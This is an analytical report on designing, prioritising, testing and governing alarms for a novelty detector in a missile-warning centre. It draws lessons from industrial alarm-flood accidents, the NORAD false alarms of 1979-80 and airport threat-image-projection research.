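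One of the alarms, for a high level in the flare drum, went off about 25 minutes before the explosion. HSE's investigators could not establish that anyone saw it. At the alarm rate of the final minutes, 200 to 300 more would have followed it within ten minutes. The investigators found that operators cancelled alarms without necessarily recognising them, so a logged acknowledgement of the drum alarm would have been poor evidence that anyone had read it.

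The flood of alarms was one of several causes. HSE's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists the faulty valve, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The refining consultant Peter Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, adds that engineers had changed the drum's pumps years earlier. The old system automatically pumped liquid out at a high rate, but the new one recycled it slowly, so more depended on operators noticing that the drum was filling.

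Milford Haven is weak evidence for the cry-wolf effect, because the operators had no time to read the alarms and could have missed one even if they trusted them. Many of the alarms were probably accurate, since much of the plant was in an abnormal state.

### An alarm has to call for an action

The main rule engineers adopted is that every alarm must require a response from the operator. Siemens, which sells control systems, quotes the definition of an alarm in ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, and concludes that a condition needing no response should have no alarm. The system can still record the condition or show it on a screen without a sound.

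Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that many of the high-priority alarms at Milford Haven were purely informative. These would not have counted as alarms under the rule.

Applying the rule to a whole plant is called alarm rationalisation. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes a review of every existing or proposed alarm by a team from several disciplines, which should draw on the operators' experience. The team decides whether each alarm is needed, how to configure it and what priority to give it, and records its reasons. This takes a great deal of work, so a plant whose alarms mostly work well can start with its "bad actors", the few that go off most often for no good reason.

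Fixing bad actors can remove most alarms but still leave too many. Suppose a plant has 2,000 alarms a day and ten faulty sensors cause 60% of them. Repairing those sensors leaves 800 a day, more than five times the usual target of 144. The team then has to review the full list of alarms.

The guidance also recommends testing proposed changes on records from the past month or year to see how many alarms would have remained. The centre could easily do the same for a novelty detector if it had kept the scores as well as the flags. Without the scores, engineers could not tell which extra inputs a lower threshold would have flagged.

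### Priorities, deadbands and delays

A common guideline is that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Under this guideline, about 100 alarms at Milford Haven should have been high priority, but nearly 1,800 were. Plants still tend to rate too many alarms as urgent. In a 2016 dissertation on data from two companies, Guy found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard limit, or roughly 25% to 30%.

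Engineers usually set an alarm's priority by how bad the consequences could be and how soon they would follow. This method doesn't work for a novelty detector, because any flag could mean that a new weapon is minutes from its target. Every flag would get the highest priority, so the crew couldn't use priority to decide which flag to check first.

Some alarms sound repeatedly because a measurement hovers around its limit. If the alarm on a tank sounds at 90% full, the readings 90.1, 89.9, 90.2, 89.8 and 90.1 set it off three times. A deadband prevents this by making the alarm clear at a lower level than the one that triggers it. With a deadband of two percentage points, the alarm sounds once and stays on until the level falls below 88%.

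A delay prevents brief spikes from triggering an alarm by requiring the reading to stay beyond its limit for a set time, perhaps ten seconds. The equivalent in a novelty detector is a persistence rule, which likewise slows detection and misses some real events.

A deadband prevents repeat alarms without delaying the first one. If a track's novelty score hovered around the threshold of 4, the detector could raise one flag and hold it until the score fell below 3. Each track would need its own deadband, because if a whole sensor shared one, a second strange object could arrive while the first flag was still up and the crew would not be alerted to it.

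### Shelving, suppression and a blowout in Oklahoma

Operators also need a way to hide an alarm they know is temporarily useless. Shelving lets an operator hide it until a time limit expires. Suppression by design hides alarms automatically. If a pump stops, for example, the system can show the pump failure and hold back the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that inevitably follow. Maintenance staff can also take an alarm out of service while they repair its sensor.

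All three methods are safer than turning the sound off, as an operator did on USS Stark, because other people can see which alarms are hidden and when they will return. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard, sets requirements for shelving records and covers reviewing alarms at shift changes and monitoring unauthorised suppression.

In January 2018 a gas well near Quinton, Oklahoma, blew out during drilling, and the fire killed five workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that both the day driller and the night driller had switched off the entire alarm system, which was one reason they missed signs that gas was entering the well. The alarms had not been set up to suit the different stages of the work, and some stages set off many unneeded alarms.

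The crew at Quinton had also skipped important checks that did not depend on alarms and would have shown whether the well was flowing. But the case is stronger evidence than Stark that nuisance alarms can lead people to disable a useful one. Two drillers on different shifts had chosen to disable the alarms, and the blowout developed slowly enough for a warning to help.

The drillers apparently had no good way to silence only the alarms that made no sense during a particular job. A novelty detector could create the same problem whenever technicians recalibrated a radar. If the crew could shelve that radar's flags for an hour, with a notice on everyone's screen, they would have less reason to silence the whole detector.

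### Target rates for alarms

Three documents set most of the targets. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the first edition of the international standard, IEC 62682, was adapted from it. The table gives the figures for one operator's console that the IChemE Safety Centre draws from these documents.

| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
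|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of new alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | 2.5% or less | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm in ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and watch the reading return to normal.

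Buyers should check which edition a supplier is quoting. The second edition of IEC 62682 (2022) made only minor technical changes and was based on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, so the ISA and IEC figures should still hold. The EEMUA figures come from the 2013 edition of *Alarm Systems*. The fourth edition (2024) still sorts alarm systems into four states, from "robust" to "overloaded", but its figures may have changed. ISA-18.2 may be due for replacement. ISA was starting work on a third edition in 2022. The online shop of ANSI, the US standards institute, now labels the 2016 edition, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, "historical", but another retailer lists it as current.

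The targets rest mainly on judgement. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* explains that they reflect the practical experience of the companies on the committees. It gives a long-term average of 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage.

An average can also hide short bursts of alarms. Nicolson (2014), in *EEMUA 191*, describes how the 2013 edition measured performance during upsets by averaging the number of alarms in each day's busiest ten minutes over a month. If a system had one alarm in the busiest ten minutes on 29 days and 250 on the thirtieth, the average would be 9.3, just within the target of 10. Those ten minutes would be only 0.02% of the month, so the system would also easily meet the target for time in flood. A detector that is silent for weeks and then raises hundreds of flags could therefore meet both targets.

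### What plants achieve

Many plants miss the targets by a wide margin, though good surveys are scarce. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reported a survey of chemical and power plants for HSE. According to Human Factors 101, an HSE research report from the same year concluded that problems like those at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable.

Later figures are mostly general statements from the trade press. *Chemical Engineering*'s "Facts at your Fingertips" says that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry, and that peaks above 250 in ten minutes are common in poor systems. That peak is about the same as the rate at Milford Haven. The magazine cites no survey for either figure, and the companies that publish such numbers often sell software to fix the problem.

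Floods on this scale still happen. In September 2022 a release of naphtha at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, caught fire and killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the accident, or about 51 every ten minutes. Even if five operators had shared them equally, each one's average rate over the 12 hours would have counted as a flood.

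Published results from alarm-reduction programmes usually compare the number of alarms before and after. The number is a weak measure of safety, because a plant can lower it by deleting useful alarms or setting their limits too high. No known public study shows that plants meeting the targets have fewer accidents.

A better test is whether operators handle problems well. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, reports a study by Nova Chemicals and the ASM Consortium, an industry research group. Operators using redesigned screens dealt successfully with 96% of abnormal situations, compared with 70% on traditional screens, and took 10.6 minutes on average instead of 18.1. They also noticed 48% of the problems before any alarm sounded, compared with 10%. The study tested screens rather than a reduction in alarms, but it measured how well operators handle problems, which alarm programmes are meant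 to improve. The results also fit the finding that the screens at Milford Haven lacked an overview.

### Operators who ignored a moderate number of alarms

The gas plant at Longford, Australia, is a closer parallel to a warning centre than Milford Haven, because its operators ignored alarms on ordinary days. Explosions there in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. *Alarm handling*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, reports that operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. During one incident there were 8,500, or 12 a minute for nearly 12 hours.

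The everyday rate works out at 13 to 17 alarms an hour, slightly above the 12 that the standards call manageable and below the 18 that Chemical Engineering uses as a limit for taking action. If two operators shared the alarms, each received little more than the target of one every ten minutes. Operators may therefore stop paying attention even at the target rate if most alarms need no action.

A familiar explanation for alarms can do as much harm as a large number of them. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline broke in Michigan. Control room staff blamed the alarms on a bubble of vapour in the line, a harmless condition they had seen before, and restarted the pumps twice. The oil leaked for 17 hours before someone outside the company reported it. A warning crew that had traced its last 50 novelty flags to new space rockets could likewise wrongly assume that the next flag was another new rocket.

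### Why the target rates don't fit a warning centre

A warning centre would gain almost nothing from adopting the industrial target, because one alarm every ten minutes adds up to 52,560 a year. A novelty detector could flag two thirds of the Space Force's 78,000 potential missile events and still meet the target. At NORAD, it could have flagged every display conference in 1980, the busiest year on record, and raised less than 8% of that number of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre cautions that the figures apply to process industries with central control rooms and that other industries need to set their own.

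The limit on time in flood is just as loose. One per cent of a year is 88 hours, and a missile attack could last less than one hour, so a detector could overwhelm the crew during every attack and every large exercise and still meet the limit.

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is more useful, because novelty flags can come in bursts. An attack with 100 new missiles would produce about 90 flags, nine times the limit if they all came within ten minutes. The software could avoid this by showing them as one episode with a running count. It would need to show objects that differed in direction or behaviour separately, or operators might miss a few missiles on another course.

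Between bursts, the difficulty is that flags are so rare, the opposite of the problem at Milford Haven. An operator who gets one alarm every ten minutes sees 72 in a 12-hour shift, while each of five crews sharing the example detector's flags would take about 13 years to see that many.

Plant operators also get regular practice with real upsets, while a peacetime warning crew gets none with real attacks. An operator who opens a valve can see whether the pressure falls, and so learn whether the alarm was real and the response right. Evidence from industry therefore probably overstates how well warning crews can handle false alarms.

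Rationalisation applies only partly to novelty detectors. Engineers can write down a tank alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the correct response, but they cannot write down the cause of a novelty flag in advance, because the detector exists for inputs that nobody foresaw. They can still specify what the crew should check when the flag appears, and remove it from the crew's screen if there is nothing for them to check.

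After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm, as quoted by Human Factors 101. Plants can meet this recommendation with automatic shutdown systems, because stopping the process is usually safe. It is harder to apply in a warning centre, which has no equivalent safe action. Automatically alerting the forces could provoke an adversary, and automatically dismissing a warning could leave them exposed. The most a designer can do is make sure that other sensors would expose the classifier's error even if the crew never noticed the flag.

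Suppression is also riskier in missile warning than in a refinery, because an adversary could exploit it by launching odd-looking rockets until a crew grew tired of the flags and hid them. Time limits and a rule against shelving flags from every sensor at once would make this harder. Permanently suppressing flags from one launch site would let the adversary launch something new from there without setting off the detector.

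## Deciding what a flag sets in motion and auditing it over the years

The harm a false flag does depends largely on the response it triggers. On 5 and 6 March 1980, test data passed for real in the US warning system. NORAD opened a Missile Display Conference each time, but no military force reacted, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). When the same thing happened on 9 November 1979, ten fighters took off, and so did the President's command aircraft for nuclear war, without him aboard, according to the National Security Archive.

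### Five possible responses

The table lists five responses to a novelty flag, starting with the least intrusive. The last column covers the case where the flag marks a new weapon and no stronger response follows.

| Response | Cost when the flag is false or harmless | Loss when the flag is true |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log entry | Storage, and some of an engineer's time later | All of the flag's value as a warning, since nobody reads the log in time |
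| Mark beside the classifier's label | A few seconds' attention, and some trust in a label that may be correct | Little, unless the crew has stopped noticing the marks |
| Automatic request for another sensor's data | Sensor time, and perhaps a gap in coverage elsewhere | Several minutes, if the second sensor can't see the object yet |
| Call to the duty officer | Perhaps ten minutes' work for the crew | Little, unless the officer assumes it is another new space rocket |
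| Conference | Time at several command posts, and possibly aircraft in the air | No warning time, though the discussion may distract officers from other evidence |

The example detector raises about 27.5 flags a year at NORAD's old pace. A display conference for each would have added less than 1% to the 3,964 that NORAD held in 1980. The greater concern is the risk of escalation. The command aircraft that took off because of a conference on 3 June 1980 stayed up for several hours. Other countries may also notice an alert. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the November 1979 incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

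A sensible default would be for the software to log and mark every flag and automatically request data from a second sensor. It would call the duty officer if that data looked threatening or failed to arrive within a set time. A novelty flag alone should never open a conference, because it contains no information about whether anyone is attacking.

The response should also depend on the classifier's label. If the label is "ballistic missile", the crew will investigate anyway. If it is "non-rocket", the flag may be the only reason anyone looks, so the second sensor's data is most useful in that case. A flag should never weaken the response that the label would trigger by itself. Otherwise, a new type of missile that the classifier labelled correctly would get a slower response than a known type.

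### A single alarm or several grades

The alternative to a single alarm is a graded one, also called a likelihood display. The detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can again serve as an example, running at NORAD's pace with an α of 1% and two unfamiliar inputs a year. A designer could call a flag "strong" if its score also exceeded the threshold for an α of 1 in 10,000, and "weak" otherwise.

| Grade | False flags a year | Correct flags a year | Share correct |
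|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.26 | 0.67 | 72% |
| Weak | 25.4 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Single alarm | 25.7 | 1.7 | 6% |

The crew would see a strong flag about once a year and would have good reason to take it seriously. But 60% of the unfamiliar inputs the detector caught would raise only weak flags, which a crew might soon learn to dismiss. An enemy who disguised a weapon as something familiar would also want it to raise a weak flag or none.

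The experiments on graded alarms gave mixed results, and a crew that has other information to check may gain little from grading. Grades may still help the crew choose a response. For example, it could call the duty officer at once for a strong flag and wait for the second sensor after a weak one.

However many grades there are, the display should show the measured share of flags that were correct. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people who had practised with an alarm overestimated its reliability when 10% of alarms were true and underestimated it when 70% or 90% were. A crew that sees a flag every few weeks would have even less to base an estimate on. The display also has to state that "72% correct" means 72% of the flagged inputs were unfamiliar, since almost none of them would be attacks.

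### What to record about each flag

An audit needs a record of what caused each flag, how long the crew took to resolve it, and what they looked at before closing it. The cause could be a sensor fault, a recalibration, a new but harmless object, or an ordinary input with an extreme score. The record also needs an "unexplained" category, or people will choose whichever cause sounds most likely.

The cause of a false alarm can be hard to establish. Two memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff file, both written the day after the Australian station's error of 6 March 1980, give different causes. One attributes the error to the operator in Australia, who put a switch in the wrong position. The other attributes it to an incorrect order from Buckley, a ground station in Colorado for the Defense Support Program (DSP), the infrared warning satellites of the time. The faulty-chip explanation for the June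 1980 false alarms was also not certain. The defence secretary told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement, according to the National Security Archive.

The time taken to resolve a flag is ambiguous too. If the median falls from twelve minutes to four over two years, the crew may have become more skilled or more careless. The software can help to distinguish the two by recording whether anyone opened the track's data or the second sensor's report before closing the flag. If nobody opened either, nobody inspected the flag. The log should also record each time someone shelves or silences the flags, including who did it and when the flags came back.

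Misses are harder to audit. In the NORAD example, about one in 12,700 unflagged inputs is unfamiliar, so an engineer who reviewed 100 unflagged inputs at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding a miss. Working backwards would be more productive. Whenever intelligence agencies identify a new object after the event, as they did with the Chinese balloons that NORAD had not detected, engineers can look up the score the detector gave it.

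### A control chart for the number of flags

A control chart compares each month's count with the range that chance alone would produce. Suppose a centre expects two flags a month and the flags are independent. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or more is

$$1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2!} + \frac{2^3}{3!} + \frac{2^4}{4!} + \frac{2^5}{5!}\right) \approx 1.7\%$$

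Six flags in a month would therefore happen by chance about once in five years, which is rare enough to justify checking the sensors and looking for drift. The table shows the effect of a lower or higher limit.

| Limit for a check | Needless checks, if the rate is still 2 | Chance of a check each month if the rate is 4 | If the rate is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | One every 19 months | 37% | 71% |
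| 6 or more | One every 5 years | 21% | 55% |
| 7 or more | One every 18 years | 11% | 39% |

With the limit at six, a doubling of the rate would go unnoticed for nearly five months on average. The chart is a backup for more sensitive rules that add up scores, such as CUSUM, but a supervisor can keep it by hand.

Too few flags should also prompt a check, because some detectors fail by no longer raising them. At this rate, 14% of months will have no flags even when the detector is working. Two such months in a row are much less likely, and a rule that called for a check after two would cause a needless one about every five years.

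The expected count has to follow the number of inputs. If inputs rose by a factor of 2.4, as NORAD's conferences did between 1979 and 1980, the centre should expect 4.8 flags a month, and 35% of months would have six or more even if nothing was wrong. Clusters cause a similar problem. If two causes a year each produced a batch of 13 flags, about 15% of months would exceed the limit. The supervisor should therefore plot the number of separate causes as well as the number of flags.

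### Learning without successes

A peacetime crew almost never sees a flag turn out to matter. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 29 publications on people searching images for targets. When targets were rare, people strongly favoured answering that nothing was there, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The bias was larger in studies where people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

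The size of the difference is uncertain because the studies compared also differed in other ways, and smaller studies reported larger effects. But a warning crew gets much the same feedback whenever it traces a flag to something harmless. Withholding the results would be a poor remedy, since the crew needs them to learn what new rockets and faulty sensors look like.

The engineers also get one-sided feedback. Every false flag gives someone a reason to complain, while a missed harmless object usually goes unnoticed, so nearly all the pressure is to raise the threshold. If engineers respond to complaints by halving α three times, from 1% to 0.125%, false flags from the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 fall from 26 a year to three, and its detection rate falls from 83% to about 60%. The crew would notice the drop in false flags, but almost certainly not that the number of unfamiliar inputs missed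 had risen from one every three years to four every five years.

### What airports have learned from seeded tests

One way to supply the missing successes is to mix test inputs with known answers into the stream. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

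Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Scores on the inserted images therefore reflect some real ability to detect threats, but they overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the smuggled items.

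The inserted images are easier partly because some look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine such images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to spot, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the simplest bags had a larger effect, lowering detection by about ten points. By analogy, a warning centre that seeded only bright, isolated tracks on quiet nights would overestimate its detection rate.

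Measuring each person's performance takes many tests. Buser and colleagues estimated that a screener needed 93 to 189 tests in half a year for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. The airport's system aimed to insert threats into 2.9% of images. At that rate, a centre with NORAD's old workload would get about 75 tests a year, or 15 for each of five crews, and giving each crew 100 would take nearly seven years. If the detector flagged every test, about three quarters of all flags would be tests, and the crews might start to assume that any flag was a test.

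A centre could instead seed one test input a month and pool the results from all its crews. If the crews handled all 12 correctly in a year, their true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Three years without a failure would lower that limit to 8%.

### Whether seeding helps with the unforeseen

Seeding may also improve people's performance, but perhaps only on the kinds of object they have seen in tests. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of letters for a rare target. When the researchers scattered 50 tests with feedback among 250 ordinary displays, students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

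The second experiment had two possible targets, T and O. When all the tests contained the same one, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested this was because the tests drew students' eyes towards shapes resembling the letter tested most often, without making them inspect more of the display.

This is a serious limitation for a centre that wants its crews ready for weapons nobody has foreseen. A crew that practised on invented space rockets might only become better at recognising space rockets. The parallel is loose, because the detector does the searching and the crew only has to investigate what it flags. A seeded test can reasonably teach the procedure of opening the data, asking for a second sensor and doubting the label. Varying the test objects widely would make it harder for crews to pass by recognising them.

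Other evidence on seeding is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to reduce missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. A centre with enough staff could have a second person review each flag before the crew closes it, without adding false data.

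### When test data enters the live system

The events of 9 November 1979 are the strongest argument against seeding a warning system. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, simulated attack data reached the operational side of NORAD's computers for three minutes, and NORAD did not conclude that no attack was under way until eight minutes after the data first appeared. An attack by submarines close offshore could have been almost over by then.

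NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) records that the Air Force afterwards spent $16 million on an off-site copy of the system. Hart and Goldwater describe it as electrically and physically separate from the complex in Cheyenne Mountain. Most tests of a novelty detector belong at such a site, where engineers can run thousands of strange inputs through a copy of the software to check whether it still flags them, with no risk to anyone.

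An off-site copy can't show how a crew on a real shift responds to a flag, so the test has to run on the crew's own screens. The errors of 1980 suggest how to keep it from spreading to other command posts. A faulty chip could create a false attack warning that year because NORAD's routine line checks had the same format as a real warning. GAO reports that NORAD switched to ordinary communications test messages and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. A seeded input should likewise have a format that no other command post's software would accept as a warning, and it should enter the system only after the point where outgoing messages branch off.

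Before the Australian test of March 1980, NORAD gave all the participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights in its command centre and opened a voice line to everyone involved. The test still went wrong, but these precautions let people recognise the error at once. The crew can't have such notice of a seeded test without spoiling the result, but the supervisor and the other command posts can. The supervisor can also stay on an open line, ready to end the test.

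Even with these limits, no seeded input on a live shift should look like an attack on North America. A simulated launch of a new space rocket is enough to test whether anyone opens the data. Simulated attacks belong in off-site exercises, and all seeding should stop during a crisis. This means live tests never cover an attack, which is the most important case. The crew may also mistake a real object that appears during a test for part of the exercise, so the screen should identify the test as soon as the crew has responded, or after a couple of minutes at most.

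Containment may also fail in ways nobody anticipated. On 14 March 1980, eight days after the Australian error, NORAD's commander wrote that strict safeguards now ruled out a repeat of the November incident. Less than three months later, the chip produced its false attack warnings. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events had not stopped.

### Who may change the detector

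Someone has to be responsible for the detector as a whole. Hart and Goldwater found that management of missile warning was split among four Air Force commands, and they doubted that anyone was treating it as one system. GAO blamed part of a five-year delay in NORAD's computer programme on similar fragmentation among eight contractors and four contracting offices.

No known public standard gives limits for changing a novelty detector, so the figures below are only starting points.

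| Change | When to consider it | Evidence to require | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Flags exceed the crew's budget for three months, and repairs or retraining would not help | A replay of the past year, listing every unfamiliar input that the new threshold would miss | The warning centre's commander |
| Lower it temporarily | The danger of attack rises | Enough staff for the extra flags, and an expiry date | The same commander |
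| Retrain | People have identified a harmless kind of object that keeps causing flags, or a sensor has changed | Off-site tests, fresh calibration, and three months running silently beside the old version | The officer responsible for the system, with an independent tester's agreement |
| Withdraw it from the crew's screens | It misses a tenth of a fixed set of strange inputs that it used to flag, or test data escapes | None beforehand | The duty officer, with the commander's confirmation within a day |
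| Restore it | Engineers have found and corrected the cause | The same tests as for a new detector | The commander and the independent tester |

The crew should be able to propose a higher threshold but not approve it, because the crew has to handle the false flags and would seldom learn of the misses. The supplier has a similar conflict of interest if its contract rewards a low number of flags. The commander would have to answer for both a missed attack and an exhausted crew, and so has reason to weigh the two risks against each other.

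Someone from outside the team should test the detector after retraining, because the side effects are easy to overlook. Once engineers add a dim new space rocket to the training data, a dim new missile may also score as familiar. The fixed set of strange inputs should therefore include simulated missiles that resemble what the engineers just added, and the tester should keep some of these missiles secret from the team.

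A faulty novelty detector has to be withdrawn quickly, but this leaves the classifier without a check on unfamiliar inputs. Until the detector returns, the crew should treat every label as if it were flagged, and the other command posts need to know that it is doing so. The software can keep scoring inputs without displaying flags, so that engineers have the data they need to find the fault.
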